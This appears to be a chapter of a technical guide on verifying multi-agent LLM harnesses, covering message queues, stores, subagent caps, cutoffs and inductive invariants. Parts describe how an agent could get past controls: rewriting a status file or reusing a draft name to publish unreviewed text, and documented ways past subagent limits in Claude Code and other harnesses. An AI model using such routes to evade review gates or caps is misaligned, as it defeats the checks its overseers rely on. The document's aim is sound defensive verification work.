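Verification would be simplest if the verifier could ignore the queues. A system is synchronizable if it produces the same sequences of sends with unbounded queues as it does when recipients read every message as soon as it is sent. Reachability is decidable for such systems. From 2011 on, Samik Basu, Tevfik Bultan and co-authors published a test for this property, first for mailboxes and later for separate queues. The test compares the sequences of sends possible without queues with those possible with queues of length one. Both systems are finite, so a program can make this comparison. The test relies on the theorem mentioned in the previous section, that longer queues add no new sequences if the two sets are equal.

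Finkel and Lozes refuted the theorem six years later, in 2017, with the example behind the harness with two drafts. The extended version of their paper also shows where the proof goes wrong. The proof takes the shortest sequence of sends that needs longer queues, and a run with queues of length one that produces all of it except the last message. According to the proof, only a full queue then prevents the agents from sending the last message. But the agents may be in stages where the harness doesn't allow that message at all.

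The harness with two drafts shows how this happens. With queues of length one, the agents can send two drafts, "go" and "close", just as they can with longer queues. But by then the editor has already read a draft, so it can never send "nothing to edit", even though the queue for that message is empty. The same sequence of sends can occur with different receipts, so it doesn't determine which stages the agents are in.

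No algorithm can always decide whether three or more agents with separate queues are synchronizable. For any agent that reads from its own queue, and any message *m*, Finkel and Lozes construct three agents that are synchronizable exactly if the original agent never receives *m*, which no algorithm can decide in general. The published test does work for two agents, and for a ring in which each agent sends only to the next.

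They also found a counterexample for mailboxes, but it is still unknown whether a correct test exists for them. Di Giusto, Laversa and Peters proved that none exists if only runs that end in designated stages count. Their proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which asks whether one can choose a sequence of word pairs so that the left-hand words and the right-hand words spell the same text. One agent sends the same choices to two writers, which send their words letter by letter to a fourth agent that compares them. The three researchers also give a correct algorithm for tree-shaped communication.

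Other results relied on the theorem. A 2012 method for deciding whether agents with mailboxes can carry out a given global plan no longer has a valid proof, and the question was still open when Finkel and Lozes published their longer account in 2023. Their example also contradicts a 2016 theorem about a related property called stability. A verifier using the published test could issue a wrong certificate, since the test would have passed the harness with two drafts for queues of any length.

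### Writing the whole conversation first

A designer can also avoid these tests by writing down the whole conversation and generating each agent's program from it. Bollig and colleagues do this with ZipperGen, a Python tool in which a global workflow describes all the agents at once. A workflow consists of messages, local actions, choices and loops. Actions are model calls, tool calls or human decisions, and the theory treats them as black boxes. Each choice and each loop has an owner, the one agent that makes the decision, using its own data. In this notation, slightly simplified, the publishing example could look like this:

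```
act Lead: draft = write(task)
act Lead: passed = no
while (not passed) @ Lead do {
    msg Lead(draft) -> Reviewer(draft)
    act Reviewer: (passed, notes) = review(draft)
    msg Reviewer(passed, notes) -> Lead(passed, notes)
    if (not passed) @ Lead then { act Lead: draft = revise(draft, notes) }
}
act Lead: publish(draft)
```

The lead can publish only after leaving the loop, and it leaves the loop only when it hasn't revised the draft since the last review.

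Projection turns the workflow into one local program per agent by keeping the steps in which that agent takes part. The reviewer's program is:

```
while (control message from Lead is "continue") do {
    receive draft from Lead
    (passed, notes) = review(draft)
    send (passed, notes) to Lead
}
```

Projection adds the control message, which isn't in the workflow, because the reviewer can't see the variable that decides whether the loop continues. Without the message, the reviewer would wait forever for another draft after its last verdict. Sometimes no ordinary message could replace the control message. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to go another round, and agent B takes one private step in each round. B has to take as many steps as there are rounds, but the workflow has no message from A to B that could tell it when to stop.

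The owner of a choice sends its decision to every other agent that appears in any branch. These messages carry a reserved tag, so no agent can confuse them with ordinary messages. The overhead is modest. For a workflow with 20 constructs and five agents, the local programs have at most 260 constructs in total.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs have exactly the same finished runs as the workflow, apart from the control messages. They also prove that the programs are free of deadlock, meaning that any partial run can be continued until all agents finish. The proof is difficult because agents move from one part of the workflow to the next at different times, so some may still be working on the first part when others have started the second. The central lemma shows that the agents can always complete the first part in a way that fits whatever has already happened in the second.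 The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument, which is reassuring because two published algorithms for similar questions turned out to be wrong.

The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes during a run. A designer declares which actions and workers the model may use, and ZipperGen rejects the workflow if it has errors in its syntax, types or use of variables. Otherwise, ZipperGen projects the workflow into local programs and runs them. The model doesn't have to match every send with a receipt in every branch, as it would if it wrote the local programs directly.

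In a small test, models had to distribute an arithmetic calculation over three calculator agents, with up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right result. In the other four, the model applied a rule for division by zero to part of the expression instead of all of it. Three weaker models never produced a valid workflow. These models are now old, but the four wrong results show that the theorem does not guarantee a correct result, since the agents finished without deadlock and still returned the wrong number.

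The theorem doesn't guarantee that a review is any good, and it covers only messages, so a reviewer with a shell could still overwrite the draft in a shared folder. The set of agents is fixed before a workflow starts, even if a model writes the workflow, so the theorem doesn't cover workflows with an open-ended number of subagents. It is always possible for every agent to finish, but a model may keep failing the draft so that they never do, and the theory doesn't yet cover a model call that never returns. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds run-time conditions, for example that a test result concerns the current version of a patch.

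### Three versions of the publishing example

Suppose a lead works with one reviewer and may send any number of comments with each draft, so no fixed queue limit holds in every run. The two agents can take turns, so half-duplex is enough. If the lead also sends new drafts while a verdict is waiting in its inbox, both queues hold messages and the exchange is no longer half-duplex. The harness can prevent this by making the lead read its inbox before sending, which is a minor constraint because the lead needs the verdict anyway.

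In the next version, the lead hands sections to several workers and exchanges messages with each of them through separate queues, while the workers don't message each other. Taking turns within each pair is enough here, although it isn't for three agents in a circle. Every message is to or from the lead, and when a pair takes turns, both agents handle their messages in the same order. So if all the messages are arranged in the lead's order, every recipient could have read each one immediately, which makes the system greedy. The lead can still send a section to one worker while another's report is waiting. If the number of workers is unbounded, the verifier has to ignore the order of the reports and count them in a Petri net.

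Suppose several agents edit and review the draft and message each other whenever they like. This system fits none of the patterns, but the verifier can leave the harness unchanged and first try the Petri net for unordered messages. If an edit invalidates review verdicts that are still in transit, the net models this with a reset, which empties the place that holds them.

If this check reports a violation that depends on messages overtaking each other, the harness can make the agents work in rounds. If each of four agents sends at most one message to each of the others per round, a round has at most twelve sends. If the designer knows in advance which agent makes each decision, they can also use a global workflow, which needs no separate check for deadlocks.

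## Files, notes and databases: when growing memory matters and when it does not

Most agents keep something on disk, such as notes, a log of tool calls or a table of customers. Any of these may grow without limit, but only some make verification harder. Whether they do depends on who writes the data and who reads it, which gives three cases. Neither of the two published classifications of agents makes this division, so it rests only on the arguments that follow.

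### Who writes and who reads

If the verifier assumes the model can output anything, notes that only the model reads don't change what the system can do, so the verifier can leave them out, like the conversation in the publishing example.

A verifier does not need to track the contents of a store that the model can rewrite at any time, even if the harness reads it. Suppose the harness allows publishing only if a file called status.txt contains the word "reviewed", and the agent has a shell that can write to this file. The model can replace the file's contents just before the harness reads them, so the verifier can drop the file and let each read return any value that the harness distinguishes, here "reviewed" or anything else. This covers every real run, because a real read also returns one of these values. It adds no impossible runs, because the model could have written that value first.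 The formal model is finite however long the file gets, and the checker correctly reports that the agent can publish unreviewed text.

The argument holds only if the agent can write to the file between any two reads, so if the harness reads the file twice in one step, both reads must return the same value in the model. If the agent loses write access in some stages, letting reads return arbitrary values still covers every real run, but it may cause false alarms.

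A store can make reachability undecidable only if the harness preserves its contents exactly and branches on them, as with a ticket database that agents can change only through the harness's own tools. Safety rules can also rely only on stores of this kind. Protecting status.txt from the shell makes the harness safer, but the verifier then has to model the file's contents.

### Two counters in a ticket system

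Consider a harness with a single agent, no subagents and no queues. It keeps one table of open tickets and one of pending retries, and at each stage it permits only the actions listed here:

| Stage | Condition | Permitted action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ticket is open | close it and schedule two retries | 1 |
| 1 | no ticket is open | move on | 2 |
| 2 | a retry is pending | complete it and open one ticket | 2 |
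| 2 | no retry is pending | move on | 3 |

If the agent starts with three tickets and no retries, it can reach stage 3 only with exactly six tickets, because the harness keeps it in stage 1 until the ticket table is empty. With more stages of this kind, the harness can run any two-counter program, so reachability is undecidable by Minsky's theorem, as it was when the counters tracked outstanding workers.

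Calvanese and Montali (2017), in *Verification of Data-Aware Processes*, use the same encoding for databases in general. A one-column table serves as a counter whose value is the number of rows. Forbidding queries that test for an empty table wouldn't rule out counters if rows can refer to each other. Calvanese and Montali also represent a counter as a chain in which each element points to the next. The counter is zero when the first and last elements are the same, and a query can check this without testing that anything is absent.

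The construction fails if the agent can also insert and delete tickets with a shell command, because the model could then make either table look empty or full at any time, as with status.txt.

### Faithful stores that need only finite models

Many harnesses keep faithful records but use only a small part of them. If a harness bases its decisions on the last four log entries and distinguishes five types of entry, there are 781 possible windows, including the shorter ones at the start. Koohestani and colleagues similarly accept a finite model of an agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls, provided that its history is bounded and it doesn't reread beyond a fixed window.

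A verifier should represent the context window by the types of entry the harness distinguishes, not by its raw text. Viriyasuthee proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, but that machine is too large to search exhaustively, because a context of 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1,000,000 possible contents.

A fixed-size summary works like a window. For example, a summary with three yes/no fields has eight possible values. If a language model writes the summary, the verifier has to assume it may write any of the eight, whatever happened before.

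A counter can also saturate, meaning it stops at a limit. If a harness permanently blocks an agent after three failed logins, the formal model needs only the values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more". This is exact as long as the count never goes down. If it can, subtracting one from "3 or more" may give 2 or "3 or more", and the model has to allow both. Proofs remain sound, but the checker may wrongly report that an agent can clear fifty tickets by closing three.

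An append-only log can grow forever without complicating verification if only a finite monitor reads it. For example, to enforce "no network access after reading customer data", the monitor reads each entry once, as the harness writes it, and remembers only whether customer data has appeared. The formal model therefore includes the monitor's state but not the log.

Retrieval can make Viriyasuthee's agents Turing-complete even though they never change their history, so the append-only log is not what keeps the model finite. A monitor that falls behind the end of the log is also a problem, because the log can then become a FIFO queue. This happens if the harness reads old entries in order and appends new ones that depend on them, and a single agent that reads its own queue is enough for undecidability.

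The remaining restriction concerns stores of names, such as customer numbers or file names, that the harness compares only for equality. New names may keep arriving, so no fixed list contains them all. Researchers studying databases and business processes have worked out when a finite model is still enough.

### Databases with a limit on what they hold at one time

Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, study a relational database with a finite set of rules. Each rule has a condition, which is a query on the current database, and an action that changes the database. An action may also ask an external service for a value, and in one version the service may return anything, even for a repeated request. An arbitrary model that fills in the arguments of a tool call behaves just like such a service.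 Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, study several agents that each have their own database and act on a shared one. Verification is undecidable in general for both kinds of system, and Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove this even for simple safety properties.

A system is state-bounded if there is a number *b* such that no reachable configuration holds more than *b* distinct values. A run may still use any number of distinct values over time, as long as they don't accumulate. Storage in bits can also grow without limit, because a single value may be a text of any length.

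For example, suppose a harness stores two file names, that of the current draft and that of the last approved draft. The agent may write a new draft under a name it chooses, and a review copies the current name into the approved field. The harness allows publishing only if the two names are equal. A run can use any number of file names, but the store never holds more than two. The following run uses four file names, and the last column shows the same run with only three names:

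| Step | Current, approved | With names A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| write plan.md | plan.md, none | A, none |
| review | plan.md, plan.md | A, A |
| write intro.md | intro.md, plan.md | B, A |
| review | intro.md, intro.md | B, B |
| write costs.md | costs.md, intro.md | A, B |
| write risks.md | risks.md, intro.md | C, B |

The name A first stands for plan.md and later for costs.md. This reuse is harmless because the store no longer contains plan.md by then, and the harness only checks whether names are equal. The checker therefore needs to search at most 12 configurations, with three choices for the current name and four for the approved one.

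The search also finds a flaw. After the first review, the agent can write new text and name it plan.md again. The two names are still equal, so the agent can publish text that nobody has reviewed. To prevent this, the harness has to reject any name already in the store. A third name is always free, so the finite model can still represent every new draft. The harness doesn't have to keep a record of names that have left the store. Calvanese and Montali point out that a rule against ever reusing a name would require a table of all past names, which can grow without limit.

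Belardinelli and colleagues prove a general version for properties that look at one configuration at a time. A finite pool of values is enough if it has *b* values, plus one for each constant in the rules and one for each argument the agents can supply in a single step. In the example, that makes 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 values. They also show that checking richer properties, which can follow a value from one configuration to another, is EXPSPACE-complete for bounded, uniform systems. In a uniform system, the rules don't depend on the actual values, apart from a fixed set of constants.

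A harness that compares version numbers by size is not uniform. In one example, a system stores a single number and raises it by one at every step. A finite version that alternates between 0 and 1 looks the same at each moment, but checking it would wrongly suggest that old numbers return in the original system.

Arithmetic can make verification undecidable even when the store is very small. A single row with two numbers never holds more than two values, but if the harness can add one to each number, subtract one and test for zero, the system can simulate a two-counter machine. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic* (Felli, Montali and Winkler, 2022) identifies a property called "finite summary" that guarantees a faithful finite model even with linear arithmetic.

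For state-bounded systems, Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that verification is decidable if the property follows each value only while it stays in the database. They report that it is undecidable for a more expressive logic that can refer to values after they have left. Belardinelli and colleagues give an algorithm for a weaker logic that also allows such references. Reachability is decidable with or without them.

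### Whether the limit itself can be checked

The verifier can check whether the number of stored values stays within a particular limit *b*. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) proves this for systems that start within the limit and are described in a logical language for actions and their effects. The method resembles the test for queue length, but it counts stored values instead of messages.

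Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether some limit exists. Montali and Calvanese (2016), in *Soundness of Data-Aware, Case-Centric Processes*, call this a major drawback of the approach. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2014), in *State-Boundedness in Data-Aware Dynamic Systems*, show that the question remains undecidable even if every table has only one column and the rules can query it only in very limited ways. Their proof translates Petri nets with resets into databases, with places as tables and tokens as rows. In their model, an action erases every table it doesn't explicitly copy, which acts as a reset. If no action can erase a table like this, the question becomes decidable, though still intractable in the worst case.

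A verifier can still run the algorithm in the 2012 paper without knowing *b*. The algorithm reuses old values where it can and always stops if the system is state-bounded, but if it keeps running, the verifier learns nothing.

The same paper gives a quick test of how data flow between tables. A system passes unless a cycle that keeps producing new values feeds another cycle that keeps old ones. A harness that requests a new session token every turn and stores all of them fails the test, while one that overwrites the previous token passes. Passing guarantees a limit, but some systems that have a limit still fail. A designer can also guarantee the limit by making the harness block any action that would exceed *b*.

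### An approval table modelled as one flag

The publishing example in the first section had a single yes/no mark. Suppose the harness now handles many drafts and stores one row per approved draft. A review adds the draft's row, and an edit deletes that row. The publish tool should look up the row of the draft it is about to publish, but the programmer wrote a query that only checks whether the table contains any row.

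A verifier who keeps the old model, with one mark for the whole table, again finds three configurations and concludes that the agent can never publish an unreviewed draft. The real harness allows this run:

| Step | Mark in the formal model | Real approval table |
|---|---|---|
| start | unreviewed | empty |
| review draft 1 | reviewed | row for draft 1 |
| edit draft 2 | unreviewed | row for draft 1 |
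| publish draft 2 | refused | permitted |

The proof is false because the model lacks an edit that leaves an approval in place. The verifier can catch this by defining the mark in terms of the table, for instance as "reviewed" if the table has at least one row, and then checking every tool against that definition. Editing draft 2 leaves a row in the table, so the mark should have stayed at "reviewed".

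The table can have any number of rows, so the results for state-bounded systems don't apply. The verifier can instead mark one arbitrary draft, as with the drafts and reviewers in the section on background subagents. The model then needs two yes/no facts: whether the marked draft has a row and whether any other draft has one. Editing another draft may leave the second fact at "yes" or change it to "no", so the model allows both.

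With the faulty query, the search finds the error in two steps. An agent reviews another draft and then publishes the marked one. Once the query looks up the right row, a search of the four combinations shows that the agent can't publish the marked draft unless it has been reviewed since its last edit. The same therefore holds for any draft.

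## Setting caps and knowing what they prove

A cap is a numerical limit on nesting depth, the number of running agents or queue length. Setting caps is simpler than limiting how agents exchange messages or what a harness stores, which takes some design work. If everything that can grow has a cap, the system is finite, and exhaustive search works again in principle.

### Who enforces the cap

If a harness refuses to start a 21st subagent while 20 are running, no run ever has more than 20 at once. A formal model with the same rule therefore has the same runs, so a complete search of the model that finds no violations proves that the harness has none.

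Suppose instead that the harness has no such rule, but the verifier stops at 20 to keep the search finite. The search is then an under-approximation, and a clean result covers only runs with at most 20 subagents. Both searches visit the same configurations and print the same verdict, so the tool's output doesn't show whether the harness enforces the cap. Someone judging a claim of verification has to check the harness itself.

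The checker can sometimes use the same test as for queue length. If no configuration within the cap allows a step beyond it, no run exceeds the cap, even without a rule enforcing it. For example, a lead that starts one worker in each of three stages and can't return to an earlier stage never has more than three workers.

The formal model also has to include what the harness does when a run reaches a cap. It may refuse the action, make the agent wait or abort the run, and each of these can leave work half finished.

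### Claude Code's limits and the ways past them

By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once per session, and the user can change both limits. The limit on running subagents requires version 2.1.217 or later, so a proof that relies on it doesn't cover older installations.

Anthropic documents several ways past the limit of 20:

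| Way past the limit | Who can use it | What can grow again |
|---|---|---|
| resume a finished subagent | language model or user | running subagents, chains of waiting agents |
| work in a session with the "ultracode" setting, where the limit is off | language model | running subagents |
| copy the conversation into a new subagent with the /subtask command | user | running subagents |
| give a new subagent a name while agent teams are on | language model | teammates, their mailboxes, the shared task list |

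The last row applies only to interactive sessions and to subagents that the main conversation starts. The named subagent becomes a teammate, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm the launch. Agents that a workflow starts have separate limits, which the verifier has to look up.

Resuming also weakens the limit on depth. In an interactive session, a subagent that resumes another can't finish until it has the result, and the resumed agent may resume a third, and so on. All of them can belong to the first layer, because a session may start any number of subagents. Anthropic documents no limit on the length of such a chain. A formal model with three layers would miss these runs. The resumed agents run in the background, so the chain isn't a call stack, and a Petri net can still cover it if the net lets agents finish without waiting for the results of agents they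 resumed.

Suppose a team has 20 test databases. A script lends one to each running subagent and takes it back when the subagent finishes. If none is free, the script hands out database 1 again, because its author had read that at most 20 subagents can run. With a cap of 20, a checker finds that two subagents never share a database. A real session needs only four steps to break this:

| Step | Running subagents | Free databases |
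|---|---|---|
| Claude starts subagents 1 to 20 | 20 | 0 |
| subagent 1 finishes and returns database 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude starts subagent 21, which gets database 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude resumes subagent 1, which also gets database 1 | 21 | 0 |

Making the script refuse when no database is free is safer than trying to close every gap. The script then enforces the cap that the property needs, and the proof no longer depends on how Claude Code counts. Even if the team blocked the message tool that resumes subagents and turned off agent teams and ultracode, the user could still type /subtask.

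### Limits in other harnesses

OpenClaw allows five layers of subagents by default and five active children per agent, so one main agent can have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active subagents. A separate limit of eight concurrent child runs also applies to each parent, so it doesn't stop the number of subagents from multiplying with each layer.

OpenClaw accepts only depth limits from 1 to 5 and child limits from 1 to 20 per agent, so a safety proof for the largest values covers every permitted setting. That proof would have to allow for up to 3,368,420 active subagents. A proof for a smaller depth can stop applying during a run, because OpenClaw applies the current depth limit to sessions that already exist. If someone raises the limit, agents at the old boundary gain the tools for starting subagents. The child limit counts only active children, so finished sessions and their histories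 can accumulate.

OpenAI's multi-agent API feature allows three active subagents by default across the whole tree, not counting the root agent. OpenAI doesn't cap this setting. An agent can interrupt another agent without deleting its context and give it more work later, so the limit doesn't bound the number of paused agents. A verifier can represent paused agents with counters if the harness distinguishes only finitely many kinds of them. OpenAI's hosted agent service allows six subagents at once by default, again not counting the coordinator.

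Codex shows the risk of relying on documentation for caps. In June 2026, OpenAI listed its defaults as six open agent threads and one level of nesting. By September, OpenAI had renamed the thread setting, stopped giving a fixed default for it, and listed no depth setting. It is unclear from the newer page whether the depth limit still applies, so a verifier should either allow deeper nesting in the formal model or inspect the installed version.

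LangGraph limits the length of a run, not the number of agents. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, a run may take 25 super-steps by default, and nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. A workflow can start one copy of a node for each item in a list whose length may be known only at run time. If a language model writes a list of a thousand topics, a thousand workers can run in a single super-step. The verifier therefore needs a counter for workers.

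The limit also applies to one run at a time. If the workflow saves its state between runs, a list that nodes append to can grow with each run, so the stored data has no bound either. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example in which the calling program raises the limit to 1,000. LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds the limit, so a proof that every job cleans up after itself has to cover runs that end this way.

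### How many configurations a cap leaves

Suppose a harness runs up to 20 agents, each with 10 local states. If it treats the agents as interchangeable, a configuration records only how many are in each state. For up to *n* agents with *s* states each, the number of configurations is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n* + *s*. For *n* = 20 and *s* = 10, that is 30,045,015, few enough for a laptop to search. The figure of about 10 million in the section on background subagents was for exactly 20 agents.

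If the harness can distinguish the agents, each of the 20 slots is either empty or holds an agent in one of 10 states. This gives 11^20 configurations, or about 6.7 × 10^20. A checker that visited a billion per second would need about 21,000 years.

Doubling a cap has very different effects on different structures:

| Structure | Cap | Configurations | With the cap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| interchangeable agents, 10 states | 20 | 30,045,015 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
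| distinguishable agents, 10 states | 20 | 6.7 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^41 |
| one FIFO queue, 5 message types | 10 | 12,207,031 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| one call stack, 10 kinds of entry | 3 | 1,111 | 1,111,111 |

Each additional message multiplies the number of possible queue contents by about five, while a 21st interchangeable agent increases the total by less than half. Reducing the number of states can help more than reducing the number of agents. Cutting the agents from 20 to 10 reduces the first row to 184,756 configurations, while cutting the states from 10 to 5 reduces it to 53,130 and still lets the harness run 20 agents.

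The sizes multiply when a system has several of these structures. The 20 interchangeable agents and the queue of up to ten messages together have about 3.7 × 10^14 configurations. If the harness limits the queue to three messages, the queue has only 156 possible contents and the total falls to 4.7 billion.

A designer should first cap the parts of the system that have no general verification algorithm, such as a queue in which order matters, a second call stack that shares data with the first, or a second counter that the harness tests for zero. A single call stack doesn't need a cap, and neither do interchangeable workers, because a Petri net can count them. In the example, the verifier can use one place for each of the 156 possible queue contents, with a token in exactly one of them, and 10 more places for the workers' states. A coverability check then covers any number of workers, so Claude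 Code's exceptions to the limit of 20 don't affect the result.

A cap can even make the check harder. OpenClaw's 3,905 subagents would have about 2.3 × 10^29 configurations with 10 states each, even if the harness treated them as interchangeable. By contrast, the backward search for the lock example needed five markings to cover every number of workers. So it makes sense to leave such a cap out of the model at first and add it only if the checker reports an error that the cap would prevent.

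### When a small number settles every number

A cutoff is a number *c* such that if a property holds with up to *c* agents, it holds with any number. If someone has proved a cutoff, capping the checker at *c* agents is enough for a full proof, even if the real system has no cap.

The shared document with a lock is a simple case. Suppose the harness records which worker holds the lock, lets a worker take it only when it is free, and frees it when the holder releases it or has held it too long. Each worker may follow any routine, as long as the workers affect each other only through the lock.

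Suppose a run with 50 workers ends with workers 7 and 31 both editing. If we delete every step involving the other 48, the shortened run is possible with just two workers and still ends with both editing. Workers 7 and 31 took the lock only when nobody held it, so nobody holds it at those points in the shortened run either. Their other steps don't depend on other workers.

So the cutoff is two. With two workers, a search finds the error caused by the timeout. If the designer removes the timeout, the search finds only three configurations once both workers have started: neither is editing, only the first is, or only the second is. This proves the harness safe for every number of workers.

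The argument fails if one worker depends on what another has done. Suppose a harness publishes a draft after five different reviewers have approved it, but the programmer forgot to also require a person's consent. A search with four reviewers misses the error because no run reaches publication. The argument doesn't apply here because deleting the other reviewers' steps would remove the approvals that made the error possible.

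In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for identical agents in a ring that pass a token to their neighbour. For properties that don't refer to the exact next step, checking a ring of two agents is enough to decide any property of a single agent in all larger rings. Properties of two neighbours need three agents, and properties of any two agents, such as "no two agents publish at once", need four. This result would suit agents that take turns editing by passing the right to edit to the next agent. They may pass along any text that only the language model reads.

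The token must not carry data that the harness acts on, such as a "reviewed" mark. Ichiro Suzuki proved in 1988 that, for rings whose members can exchange more than a bare token, no algorithm can decide whether a property holds at every ring size.

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio (2016) extended the approach to multi-agent systems with a fixed set of roles and any number of agents in each. Their method compares the possible behaviour of an agent in each role with that of the environment. If one can imitate the other in a suitable sense, the method computes a cutoff, and an ordinary model checker can then check systems up to that size. The method always finds a cutoff for one of the three kinds of agent interaction they study. For the other two, it may find none, but any cutoff it finds is correct.

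Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems with one system for each number *n*, whether a property holds for all *n*. The harness that runs a two-counter program with A-workers and B-workers shows why. Suppose the harness allows at most *n* outstanding workers of each kind and ends the run if the program needs more. For every *n*, the system is finite, so a search can check it.

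If the program halts, its counters reach some largest value, and the stage "stop" is reachable exactly when *n* is at least that value. If the program never halts, "stop" is unreachable for every *n*. A cutoff exists in both cases, but no algorithm can compute one from the harness's description, just as none can compute a sufficient queue length.

### Do errors appear at small numbers?

Many verifiers check small numbers without a cutoff, expecting most errors to show up there. Two studies of ordinary software partly support this expectation.

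Madanlal Musuvathi and Shaz Qadeer (2007) tested multithreaded programs by limiting how often the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued, but not how often it switches away from a waiting thread. Their method explores all runs with no such interruptions, then all runs with one, then two, and so on. For a fixed number *c* of interruptions, the number of runs grows with the length of the threads as a polynomial of degree *c*, whereas without a limit it grows exponentially.

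Two checkers that use the method found nine previously unknown errors in several real programs, each in a run with at most two interruptions. However, a search that tries runs with fewer interruptions first will tend to find errors of this kind, because it may run out of time before it reaches runs with many interruptions. The error in the C# transaction manager required four context switches, so a limit of two would miss some errors.

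Ding Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Three machines were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures, and two were enough for 84 percent. Most failures needed more than one event, such as a request followed by a crash, but 90 percent needed no more than three events.

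This is better evidence about how large a system must be for an error to occur, because the sample doesn't depend on a tool that looks at small cases first. The sample still over-represents failures that developers managed to explain, and failures that depend on many machines are probably harder to explain. The figures also cover only accidental failures. An attacker who can steer an agent will look for the remaining 2 percent, so even a high percentage is weak reassurance for a security property.

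Neither study covers agent systems. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures of systems with several language-model agents into 14 types, but the list doesn't show the minimum number of agents or messages each failure requires. Some errors probably need more agents than in ordinary software, because harnesses contain numerical limits and errors often occur where a limit takes effect. The script with 20 databases fails only with a 21st subagent, so a search with up to five would report it as safe.

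Verifiers can often avoid this problem by scaling the numbers down together. With two databases and a limit of two running subagents, three subagents are enough to produce the same error, and the search is tiny. Checking the smaller system doesn't prove the larger one correct unless the harness treats every value of the limit in the same way, which someone has to show separately.

A team can also collect the missing figures for its own harness by reproducing each error in the checker and lowering one cap at a time until the error disappears. The smallest caps at which the error still occurs are a reasonable starting point for the next check.

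## Proving a property when no algorithm covers the system

A verifier may still be able to prove a particular harness safe when no algorithm covers its class. If the designer can explain why the harness is safe, the verifier can turn that explanation into an inductive invariant. If nobody can explain it, an automatic over-approximation takes less work to try first. A designer who can still choose the language in which agents write their actions can pick one whose type checker rejects violations before anything runs.

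### Approvals that carry a version number

Suppose several agents edit one draft while a reviewer sends approvals to a publisher through an unbounded queue. An approval of an old version must not allow a newer one to be published. The harness therefore increments the draft's version number at every edit and labels each approval with the version reviewed. The publish tool works only if the publisher's latest approval has the draft's current version number, and it checks this and publishes in one step.

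The restrictions on messaging don't help here, because they only work with a finite set of message types. A finite pool of names doesn't help either, because the queue can hold any number of different versions.

In the proof, *v* is the draft's current number, *r* is the number of the last version the reviewer reviewed, *Q* is the queue, and *p* is the number on the last approval the publisher read. *R* is the set of all numbers whose text has passed review. The property is that if *p* = *v*, then *v* is in *R*. The harness doesn't have to store *R*, which is used only to state this property.

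An inductive invariant has to hold at the start and survive every step, and here it must also imply the property. The property itself fails this test. Suppose *v* is 3, an approval for version 3 is in the queue, *R* is empty, and the publisher has read nothing. The property holds, but the next receive makes *p* equal to 3 and breaks it. No run leads to this configuration, but the property alone doesn't exclude it. A stronger statement does:

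> (a) *r*, *p* and every number in *Q* are in *R*. (b) No number in *R* is greater than *v*.

At the start, *v* is 1 and everything else is empty, so (a) and (b) hold. Each step preserves them:

| Step | What changes | Why (a) and (b) still hold |
|---|---|---|
| edit | *v* rises by 1, and the new text counts as unreviewed | by (b), the new number isn't in *R*, so no approval carries it |
| review | *r* becomes *v*, and *v* joins *R* | *r* is in *R*, and *v* isn't greater than itself |
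| send | a copy of *r* joins the end of *Q* | by (a), *r* is in *R* |
| receive | the first number in *Q* becomes *p* | by (a), that number is in *R* |
| publish | nothing, and the tool works only if *p* = *v* | by (a), *p* is in *R*, so the current text has passed review |

These five arguments cover every queue length and any number of edits. With several reviewers, each has its own *r* and the proof stays the same. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the queue, so it also holds if the queue loses, repeats or reorders approvals. It fails if an agent can forge an approval, for example by writing to a mailbox file, because (a) is then false.

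A failed step in the proof often points to a real error. Suppose the harness stores the version number as a single digit, so that 0 follows 9. Ten edits after version 3, a new text is also numbered 3, and an old approval for version 3 may still be in the queue. The edit step then no longer preserves (a), and the publisher can publish unreviewed text. The proof also treats a review as one step. If reviewing takes time, the harness has to record the version number when the reviewer opens the draft, and the reviewer has to read a fixed copy.

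### Finding invariants and writing proofs

*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) notes that inferring invariants for infinite-state protocols is undecidable in general, and that even checking a given invariant can be undecidable. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) makes the check automatic by having the user write the invariant in a restricted logic. *Decidable Inductive Invariants for Verification of Cryptographic Protocols with Unbounded Sessions* (D'Osualdo and Stutz, 2019) gives a procedure that decides whether an invariant is inductive for a class of cryptographic protocols with unlimited sessions. The invariant then serves as a certificate that anyone can recheck.

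Finding the invariant used to take experts weeks or months. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) reports that it took about three weeks for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across machines, and cites another effort that took one to two months.

Language models now do much of this work. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older method called IC3, which keeps a series of formulas that over-approximate what the system can reach in 0, 1, 2 and more steps. IC3 looks for a configuration that the last formula allows and that can violate the property in one step, such as the one with the approval for version 3. If no configuration allowed by the previous formula leads to it in one step, IC3 adds a clause that excludes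 it. When two neighbouring formulas become equal, that formula is an inductive invariant.

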